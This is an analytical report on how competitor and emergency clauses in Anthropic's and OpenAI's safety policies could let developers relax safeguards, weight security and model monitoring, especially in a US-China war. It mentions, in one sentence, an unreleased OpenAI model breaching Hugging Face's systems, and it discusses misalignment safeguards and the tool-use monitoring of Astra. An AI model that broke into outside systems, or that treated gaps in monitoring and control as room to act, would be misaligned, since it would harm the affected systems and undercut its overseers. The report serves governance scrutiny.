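# National-security and competitor clauses in AI developers' safety policies, and what they would permit in wartime

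## What safety policies promise and how they can be relaxed

An AI developer's safety policy is a document that sets out how the developer will keep its most capable models from contributing to a catastrophe. It covers a few extreme dangers, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

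Developers wrote these policies voluntarily, and all of them kept some discretion over their commitments. Several may relax their safeguards, or decline to promise them, if rivals do not adopt the same ones. The rival is usually another company, but in a war between the United States and China it could be a laboratory working for the enemy. The developer's own government could also be a customer asking for fewer restrictions.

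### Three documents

A safety policy is one of three documents that determine what a model may do and for whom. The others are the usage policy, which sets rules for customers, and the government contract, which applies when the customer is a state.

A safety policy governs whether a developer may keep training a model, whether it may release the model, and what protections it must have in place. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, uses two capability levels. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the lower level, High, needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model that reaches the upper level, Critical, also needs them during development. A rule about customers could not cover development, because a model has no customers at that stage.

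OpenAI used the same revision to move persuasion risks out of its safety policy. It said it would handle them by other means, including a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. That restriction applies even when a model has crossed no catastrophic threshold. Bans on military use also belong in usage policies or a company's published principles, so a developer can lift one without changing its safety policy.

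A government contract binds one customer and can give that customer terms nobody else gets. The US Department of Defense has sought a term known as "all lawful uses", which would let it use a model for anything the law allows, without further limits set by the developer. Whether it gets that term depends only on the contract. The one connection between Anthropic's contracts and its safety policy is that a designated Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. The review is narrow because the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with wide access and some autonomy, and the automation of research. A contract for ranking bombing targets, for example, might pass easily unless the model had enough independence and access to fall under the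 sabotage threshold. Anthropic expects that threshold may one day apply to systems inside governments.

### If-then commitments

The core of a safety policy is a conditional promise. In a post about its third policy, Anthropic (2026) describes its first as an if-then commitment, requiring the developer to put stricter safeguards in place if a model passes a certain level of ability.

Anthropic set one of its capability thresholds at models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. The developer tests new models against the threshold, ideally using a copy that no longer refuses dangerous questions, because refusals would hide what the model can do. If the model reaches the threshold, the required safeguards apply. Anthropic's include classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts and answers and block the dangerous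 ones, and stronger protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run the model without restrictions. Anthropic activated these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025.

If the safeguards are not ready, the developer is supposed to stop. When Anthropic (2023) launched its first policy, it wrote that the policy implicitly required a temporary pause in training if its models outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute for AI governance, describes that policy as a firmer commitment to pause both development and deployment. Without a pause, a developer would lose very little by not having a safeguard ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Microsoft, for instance, promises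 to pause both if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. METR's count used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with one that ties a halt much more closely to what its competitors are doing.

Deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous capability level takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic conceded in 2026 that its preset levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with human participants took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with hacking. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company could not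 rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. Anthropic says it responded to its own doubts by applying the safeguards anyway. An ambiguous test result does not compel that choice, though, and a company under pressure to supply an army could decide not to apply them.

Some developers have tried to rely less on judgement. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. At OpenAI, by contrast, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides and can accept whatever risk remains.

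### Absolute and marginal risk

Suppose a developer's model could coach an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and its safeguards stop most attempts. The absolute risk is the total chance of catastrophe from that developer's models, whatever anyone else does. Now suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. Anyone the first developer turns away can use the rival's model instead. The marginal risk is the chance of catastrophe that the first developer's models add to the danger already present. The rival's release lowers this marginal risk, even though the first developer's models haven't changed.

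A developer's promise to keep absolute risk low holds however its rivals behave, but a promise to keep marginal risk low gets easier to keep as they behave worse. Several developers could each correctly find that they add little risk, even though the total risk from all of them is large. Anthropic shows some awareness of this problem in its current policy, which commits the company to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own marginal contribution may be limited.

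Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to careless ones. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also cited practical obstacles, including an unfavourable political climate and a finding by the research organisation RAND that the strictest standard for protecting model weights is not currently achievable and will probably require help from the national security community. In wartime, a developer that wanted the strongest protection against theft would have to ask for help from the same government that might be pressing it to loosen other safeguards.

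### The Seoul commitments

The nearest thing to a common promise across the industry dates from 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments opened a summit on AI in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them:

- from the United States, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
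- from Canada, Cohere
- from France, Mistral AI
- from South Korea, Naver and Samsung Electronics
- from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- from China, Zhipu.ai

The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined in February 2025: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not on the list.

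In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in plain text by AGORA, each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. In the extreme, a company that has no way of holding a risk under its threshold promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The sentence has no exception for careless rivals or emergencies.

The promise is still weaker than it looks, because each company sets its own thresholds. It may base them on model abilities, estimates of risk, the deployment setting or other relevant factors. Nothing in that list stops a company from defining its threshold in terms of marginal risk. The signatories may also change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. The commitments are voluntary, and Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, said in the UK government's announcement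 that regulation would have to accompany them.

The text also gives a role to "home governments", the governments of the countries where the companies are headquartered. Companies are to take their advice on thresholds, as appropriate, and share with them details too sensitive to publish. Fourteen of the twenty signatories are headquartered in the United States or China, so a war between the two countries would put their home governments on opposing sides.

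The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists six that had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. Going by this index, an American developer whose safeguards depend on those of its rivals would have had no framework from a Chinese signatory to compare with its own.

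### Five ways to relax a safeguard

A developer can loosen its safeguards under a competitor clause, an emergency clause, or an exception for trusted or government users. It can also loosen them by amending its policy, or a state can compel it to do so.

A competitor clause makes safeguards depend on what other developers do. OpenAI, for example, may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. An emergency clause depends on events such as reckless AI development by a hostile state. In a war, a developer might be able to invoke either clause on the same facts, so it would matter which one requires more proof or public disclosure.

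An exception for trusted users lifts some safeguards for particular people and keeps them for everyone else. There are good reasons for this, since safety testers sometimes need answers that a filter would block. Anthropic's current policy provides for such exemptions from its classifiers. When the company first planned them in October 2024, it intended to vet each partner for overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use, and to treat that vetting as a substitute for the safeguard it removed. A defence ministry would be an obvious applicant. The public might not notice an exemption, because the product everyone else uses would stay the same.

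Unlike the other ways of relaxing a policy, compulsion by the state does not require the developer's agreement. A government may have legal powers to order a company to supply a product, or may threaten its business until it does. A company's own policy cannot override a valid legal order.

All twelve safety policies in METR's survey provide for updates, and a company could rewrite its policy even without such a provision. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management with governance powers over the company. This procedure does not let the Trust veto a change.

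Some of Anthropic's amendments tightened the policy and others loosened it. An amendment in April 2026 gave the Trust the power to call for an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, its periodic published assessments of the dangers of its models. In October 2024, Anthropic had just missed the three-month deadline for a full evaluation by three days when it lengthened the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had favoured frequent testing over thorough testing.

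The May 2025 amendment bears more directly on war. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had excluded only one kind of insider from the threats it covered, the highly sophisticated employee compromised by a foreign state. In the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic edited a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders generally. It called the revision minor because, at that level of model capability, the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and much less from theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. That reasoning may well be sound, but the amendment removed from the standard employees working for a foreign government, whom a developer would worry about in wartime.

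So far, the law mainly requires disclosure. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. As worded, the law could leave the public to learn of a relaxation weeks after it took effect. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, but that commitment is part of the policy, so Anthropic can amend it too. It is also unclear how far, if at all, the California law applies to the safety policies, since both Anthropic and OpenAI address legal requirements in separate compliance documents. For example, OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and applies the relevant parts of it in a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework.

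### What texts and conduct can show

A safety policy is better evidence of what a developer has permitted itself to do than of what it will do, especially when the developer can rewrite the policy itself. Past conduct is a better guide, but much of what outsiders know about it comes from the companies. Anthropic itself reported its late evaluation. It has now committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

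Other kinds of evidence are also limited. Conclusions from arguments and formal models about whether a rival's carelessness is a good reason to relax a policy hold only under their assumptions. A lawsuit produces a judge's reading of one set of facts. Statutes establish what a government may demand, but not whether it would. A worked scenario can show which provisions would apply and in what order, but it gives no estimate of how likely the events are. No war between major powers has broken out since the first safety policy appeared in September 2023, so neither the policies nor the developers' conduct has been tested in one.

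## Anthropic's competitor provisions from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Anthropic refused to treat careless rivals as a reason for weaker safeguards. In 2024, it added a footnote reserving the right to do so. In 2026, as part of a complete rewrite of the policy, it dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever anyone else did.

### The pause commitment of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they were and set security and deployment measures for each level. If Anthropic fell behind on those measures, it had to pause scaling or delay releasing new models (Anthropic, 2023). The policy defined scaling to include better algorithms as well as more computing power, so Anthropic could not have continued scaling during a pause by training more efficiently.

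Anthropic measured a model's danger against a baseline of what people could do without advanced AI, for example with search engines and textbooks. If defences against biological attack improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find, a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 and need weaker safeguards. But in footnote 5, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from this baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". If other models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

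This ruled out marginal risk as a reason for relaxing. The policy did have a separate clause for extreme emergencies.

### The footnote of 2024

Thirteen months later, Anthropic reversed this position in another footnote, in version 2.0. The same words appear in footnote 17 of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", the measures a model needs once it reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic could do so if another actor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk.

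If Anthropic did this, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to take regulatory action that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Neither duty limits how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards. Anthropic did not specify what evidence it would need about the other actor, and it could relax them before that actor had crossed the threshold. "Actor" covers more than companies, so a Chinese state laboratory would qualify. If a war with China led Anthropic to relax its safeguards, it would have to lobby for regulation in Washington when officials there might want fewer restrictions on AI.

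The footnote is attached to the sentence on how Anthropic amends its policy, so Anthropic probably meant that any lowering of its safeguards would go through the ordinary amendment procedure. If so, the footnote gave the company little new power and served mainly to disclose one reason Anthropic might amend the policy.

The footnote was poor notice, because the changelog for version 2.0 lists eleven notable changes and omits it. In the same changelog, Anthropic described the update as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

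Anthropic kept part of its 2023 position. It decided whether a model had reached the biological weapons threshold by comparing the model with the online resources available in 2023. A rival's later release therefore could not make Anthropic's model look less dangerous in this comparison, although it could now lead Anthropic to protect the model less.

The duty to pause remained in force unless Anthropic used the footnote. If the company could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If interim measures fell short, the company would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also stop training any model of comparable or greater ability until it met the ASL-3 security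 standard, but a lack of deployment safeguards alone would not stop training. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the unilateral pause. It now has two columns of safeguards for each capability threshold: the company's own plans, which it expects to achieve regardless of what other companies do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic gave competition between developers as the reason, although it released the new version during its talks with the Pentagon.

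The gap between the columns is widest for models that could automate research. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress needed, at a minimum, security that would protect its weights from state-level attackers. Version 3.0 recommends, rather than requires, that a developer make a strong case that neither using nor stealing the model would make anyone, including a team backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security roughly in line with level 4 on RAND's scale.

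Anthropic's own plan for such models is more modest. It will complete "moonshot" research projects on security, keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish Risk Reports with outside review. It says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced alone. This more modest plan would matter a good deal in a war with China, because the older requirement was meant to stop theft by attackers such as Chinese intelligence services.

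Anthropic's plans are firmer for lower capability levels. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help an amateur make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, whatever its rivals do. Footnote 17 of the second policy would have let it lower those protections, so the third policy is stricter on paper on this point.

I would not put too much weight on that, 

because Anthropic describes the column of company plans as a mere overview of commitments made elsewhere. Elsewhere, the company may depart from the safeguards described in a Risk Report as long as it tracks the departure and reports it, generally in the next Risk Report. It should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. Temporary changes do not come under that expectation.

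### The three scenarios of Appendix A

Some duties to delay remain in Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors". They apply in three scenarios, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the February wording for all three. No later version had been found by early October 2026.

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence required | Duty | Delay required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
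| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or imminently will, and no competitor will soon have one | Clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors that have a highly capable model, or soon will, can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk | Strong evidence about all of them | Meet or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as Anthropic can assess it | Yes, until it does so |
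| General upleveling (raising standards) | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence that the competitor has implemented it | Make a significant effort to meet or exceed that standard | Not necessarily |

Both duties to delay depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic currently defines by the automation of AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). A dramatic acceleration in AI progress also meets the threshold if it probably relates to automation.

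Anthropic uses "dramatic acceleration" to mean double the normal rate of progress. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. Under Version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared progress with the rate the company would expect if AI contributed little to the research. Since July, progress must be double both that rate and the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has observed without much help from AI. Progress does not meet the threshold if AI tools only offset a slowdown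 that has other causes.

Anthropic said that it wants to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and that this has proven difficult to define. That may well be a sensible way to identify the danger, but the July revision also means that a duty to delay could begin later than under version 3.1, even though the scenarios did not change.

### When Anthropic has no duty to delay

The most important gap is a close race with a careless rival. If Anthropic and a Chinese laboratory were both a few months from a highly capable model, and the laboratory had no serious safeguards, Anthropic would not have to delay. It would not be clearly in the lead, because a competitor would soon have such a model, and not all its competitors would have strong safety measures. It might still have to try to copy a good safeguard from another company, but it could do so without delaying anything.

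Anthropic would have no duty to delay if even one rival could not show that it had contained the risk. For example, if four American companies could show this and one Chinese laboratory could not, Anthropic would not have to delay until it matched the four.

Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it cannot tell how close its rivals are or what precautions they take, because the policy requires delay only when there is clear evidence that they are behind or strong evidence that they are safe. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. In a war, Chinese laboratories would presumably disclose even less than they do now. The policy does not define "competitor", so it is unclear whether a secret military programme would count.

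A delay can also end before Anthropic has made its models safe. When Anthropic is in the lead, its duty to delay begins only if it has clear evidence of the lead, but ends once it no longer believes the lead is significant. An intelligence briefing about a fast-moving Chinese project might be enough to change that belief.

Finally, neither duty to delay covers a model that is dangerous in some other way, such as one that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen but could not automate AI research. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against that danger, but Appendix A would not require it to delay the model.

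In April 2026 Anthropic added that none of this prevents it from being more cautious. It said it would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even in cases that Appendix A does not cover. It described that version's changes as mostly clarifications, and this one seems to be, because nothing in version 3.0 had stopped Anthropic from pausing voluntarily and the addition does not require it to.

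### What Anthropic must do when marginal risk decides

Whether marginal-risk reasoning is sound is a separate question, but the policy attaches some procedure to it. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, its Risk Report must address four further matters:

- how its current and future models compare with those of relevant competitors, in both ability and safeguards
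- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or building more capable ones
- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage appropriate regulation

The new rule requires more explanation than footnote 17 did. A reader of the Risk Report should be able to see which rivals Anthropic had in mind and how much they mattered to the decision. But the new rule is weaker on lobbying. The footnote required Anthropic to invest significantly in making the case for regulation, while the new rule requires it to describe the steps it took.

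Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The Trust could therefore veto a Risk Report that cited a Chinese rival's carelessness, but it has no veto over changes to the policy, so it could not stop the board from removing the requirement for its approval.

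The rule has two other weaknesses. Anthropic does not define what counts as a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the officer may end up deciding whether their own approval is enough. It is also unclear when approval must be sought. The rule mentions only the Risk Report, which appears every three to six months, but Anthropic can release a model between reports with a separate analysis of its risks. Read literally, the rule might allow Anthropic to release a model on marginal-risk grounds and seek the approval of the board and the Trust months later.

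### Whether version 3.0 broke a promise

Critics of version 3.0 say that Anthropic broke a promise on which its employees and outsiders had relied. The older texts support the claim about reliance. In versions 2.0 and 2.2, Anthropic committed to preparing its staff for possible pauses in training and to running exercises for scenarios that included a pause, so employees could reasonably take the prospect of one seriously.

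Outsiders had grounds too, because Anthropic opened both versions by describing its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures. It added that the policy helped fulfill its promises to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Version 3.0 mentions neither set of promises.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the revision against its critics. The older texts also offer some support for his side. Anthropic wrote in version 1.0 that it would update the policy periodically as it learned more. Near the end of version 2.0, sixteen months before the revision, it warned that careless rivals might lead it to lower its safeguards. By its own account, Anthropic changed the policy before the situation it feared had arisen, so it withdrew the commitment in advance rather than training a dangerous model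 while the commitment was still in force.

That defence answers the charge of breach better than the complaint about reliance. The warning was in a footnote that Anthropic left out of its list of notable changes, while the opening page still advertised the commitment. Anthropic had also already considered and rejected, in footnote 5 of version 1.0 in 2023, the argument that other developers' dangerous models might excuse its own. A reader could reasonably have concluded that pressure from rivals would not change the policy.

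GovAI viewed the change more favourably, arguing that candour about what a company will do is better than a commitment it would not keep. If Anthropic would never have paused alone while a rival caught up, the old policy gave governments and employees false assurance, and they are better off knowing. This argument is persuasive, but it depends on an untested prediction about what Anthropic would have done.

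A commitment can also be useful even if the company might eventually abandon it, because people work to avoid triggering it. Anthropic counts this pressure among its policy's past successes and hopes to recreate it with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals against which it will grade its own progress. Missing a goal would be embarrassing but would not require Anthropic to stop training.

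## Competitor provisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025, six months after Anthropic published its footnote. Under the clause, in a section headed "Marginal risk", OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for its own models if another developer builds a dangerous system without comparable safeguards and four conditions are met. As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's footnote, which set no minimum level of safeguards. But OpenAI leaves most of the key terms undefined, and its chief executive decides how to apply them unless the board intervenes.

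### What triggers the clause

OpenAI describes the trigger in three slightly different ways. In its announcement, it refers to a rival that "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", and in the framework's list of changes, to an actor that releases a system OpenAI would rate High or Critical. The clause itself also covers a rival that develops such a system without releasing it.

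That difference could matter in a war, because a Chinese military laboratory would be unlikely to release its best model. Building the model could be enough to trigger the clause as worded. The clause applies to any "frontier AI model developer", so the rival does not have to be a company.

The clause is narrower than Anthropic's footnote in two other respects. Anthropic could act when another actor was about to cross a threshold, while OpenAI has to confirm that the event has already happened. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards only in the capability area concerned. The three areas it tracks are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. If a Chinese developer recklessly released a hacking model, that would give OpenAI no grounds for weakening its protections against biological weapons.

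The word "comparable" is harder to interpret. OpenAI plans separate protections against malicious users, models that act contrary to their developer's intentions, and theft. A Chinese laboratory might guard its model's weights closely but barely screen users' requests. OpenAI does not say whether a rival must fall short on all three kinds of protection or only one, or whether OpenAI could then lower all three of its own.

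### The four conditions

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done what the clause describes. The clause sets no standard of proof, requires no outside check and does not commit OpenAI to publishing the evidence. OpenAI could test a released model directly, but for an unreleased one it would have to rely on leaks, government intelligence or the rival's own account.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for common safety standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report on the proposal, OpenAI said it had paused training, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It suggested basing capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded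 that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. If OpenAI lacks this information in peacetime, it would struggle to confirm much about a Chinese laboratory during a war. The clause would then be almost unusable if "rigorously" were read strictly, though an intelligence briefing might satisfy a looser reading.

OpenAI must also assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it does not define a meaningful increase. If a rival's unprotected model created a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, weaker safeguards at OpenAI might raise the total to 2.1 per cent. The risk would be 5 per cent higher, which amounts to 1,000 additional expected deaths a year. OpenAI could call the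 increase small or large depending on which figure it used.

This condition should still rule out some uses of the clause. The usual argument for relaxing a filter is that people whom OpenAI turns away can get the same help elsewhere, but they cannot get it from a model kept inside a Chinese military laboratory. If OpenAI loosened its public filters in response to a secret project, it would bring back most of the risk that the filters had prevented. If OpenAI assesses that risk honestly, it should therefore reject the change, even though the trigger covers unreleased models. Similarly, a rival's poor security does not justify making OpenAI's own model easier to steal.

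The third condition requires OpenAI to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It does not have to give advance notice, name the rival, describe the safeguards it has weakened or publish its assessment of the risk. A one-sentence statement would probably be enough. Naming the rival would be useful, since the rival could then dispute the claim or improve its safeguards. OpenAI separately promises to publish information about the safeguards on models beyond the High threshold when it releases them, but it may summarise or redact that information to protect safety or intellectual property.

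Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and "share information to validate this claim". The required level of protection therefore falls as the rival's safeguards weaken. If a Chinese laboratory blocked no dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet this condition by blocking very few. The condition on overall risk might stop OpenAI well before that point, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself. OpenAI also does not say who would receive the validating information, so it might share it only with the US government.

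*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 revision, criticises the High standard as too vague to show what level of assurance would suffice. That vagueness would make it hard for outsiders to tell how far OpenAI had dropped below the standard.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group gives advice, but the same leadership appoints its chair and, for one-year terms, its members, and can act without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

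Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role. OpenAI's board can stop a relaxation by intervening, but nobody outside management has to approve one beforehand. In a fast-moving war, the company might already have released the model by the time the board reviewed the decision a few weeks later.

A dispute over another part of the framework shows that OpenAI's interpretation can affect which safeguards apply. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of omitting required safeguards against misalignment after it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking capability. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that those safeguards were required only if the model could also act independently over long periods, and said the model had not demonstrated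 this ability.

The framework gives each side some support. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risks of a model rated High for hacking, but when listing the required safeguards, it calls for protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use without limiting this to models with long-range autonomy. The experts' reading seems closer to the plain wording, but OpenAI acted on its own reading. It could also apply its own reading of "comparable" or "meaningfully".

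*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins et al., 2025) compares what the framework permits with what it claims, and concludes that the framework guarantees no risk-mitigation practices. That is hard to dispute as a reading of the text, since the chief executive may accept any remaining risk, but OpenAI may still apply the safeguards without a guarantee.

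### Rivals in ordinary safeguard decisions

OpenAI also takes rivals into account when it decides whether a model's ordinary safeguards are good enough. It tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider the model's abilities, the associated risks, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the "baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline risk, the group reviews other developers' models that have crossed a threshold, along with any public evidence of their safeguards.

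None of the competitor clause's conditions apply to this review, so OpenAI does not have to announce that a rival's model affected the result or show that its own protections are better. OpenAI also does not explain how the baseline should affect the decision. The group might accept weaker safeguards because a dangerous model is already available, or it might use the baseline only to check whether the competitor clause applies.

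The second reading makes better sense of the framework, because the four conditions would be pointless if OpenAI could get the same result without them. But the text does not exclude the first reading, which would be convenient for a company under pressure. The company could find the weaker safeguards sufficient and would then have no relaxation to announce.

Rivals have less influence on whether OpenAI considers a model dangerous. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and High ability in AI research against its own researchers' 2024 baseline, so a new Chinese model would not change either comparison. As Anthropic could under its 2024 policy, OpenAI could respond to a rival's release by reducing the protection on a model it still considers just as dangerous.

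### Critical models and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's competitor clause covers Critical models as well as High ones. For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework lists this halt among its safeguard guidelines, so the chief executive could argue that the competitor clause allows OpenAI to lift it.

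Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover critical-risk models, but it also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards and that OpenAI meet the four conditions. The revision was still a large change. Goldman and Kahn noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk.

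In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It appears not to have done so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra the company's first Critical model, for its hacking ability, and still cited the framework announced in April 2025.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising the framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that extended beyond the current framework, but did not mention the competitor clause. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on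 a framework to codify its new practices.

The latest account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement framework by that date, so the April 2025 clause probably still applies.

The delay makes the clause hard to apply to Astra. The framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI announced many of its protections for Astra in posts instead. In August, for example, it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which it estimated took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being checked. A company racing a Chinese laboratory might want to use that computing power for other work.

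If OpenAI dropped the monitoring, it could argue that it had changed only a practice described in a post and did not need to invoke the competitor clause. The four conditions would then not apply. A new framework that set a Critical standard would make this argument harder to sustain.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May 2026 compliance document for California and the European Union, contains no competitor clause. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels without further protections. The document also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Relaxing safeguards might therefore be unacceptable under the Frontier Governance Framework even if it did not meaningfully increase the risk of thousands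 of deaths.

This barrier is weaker than it appears. OpenAI does not put a number on acceptable risk, and its assessments may draw on market analyses and insights from other deployed models, so rivals could affect the result. The document also applies mainly to OpenAI's released models, and only in some cases to models it uses internally, so it would often not cover decisions to relax a safeguard during development.

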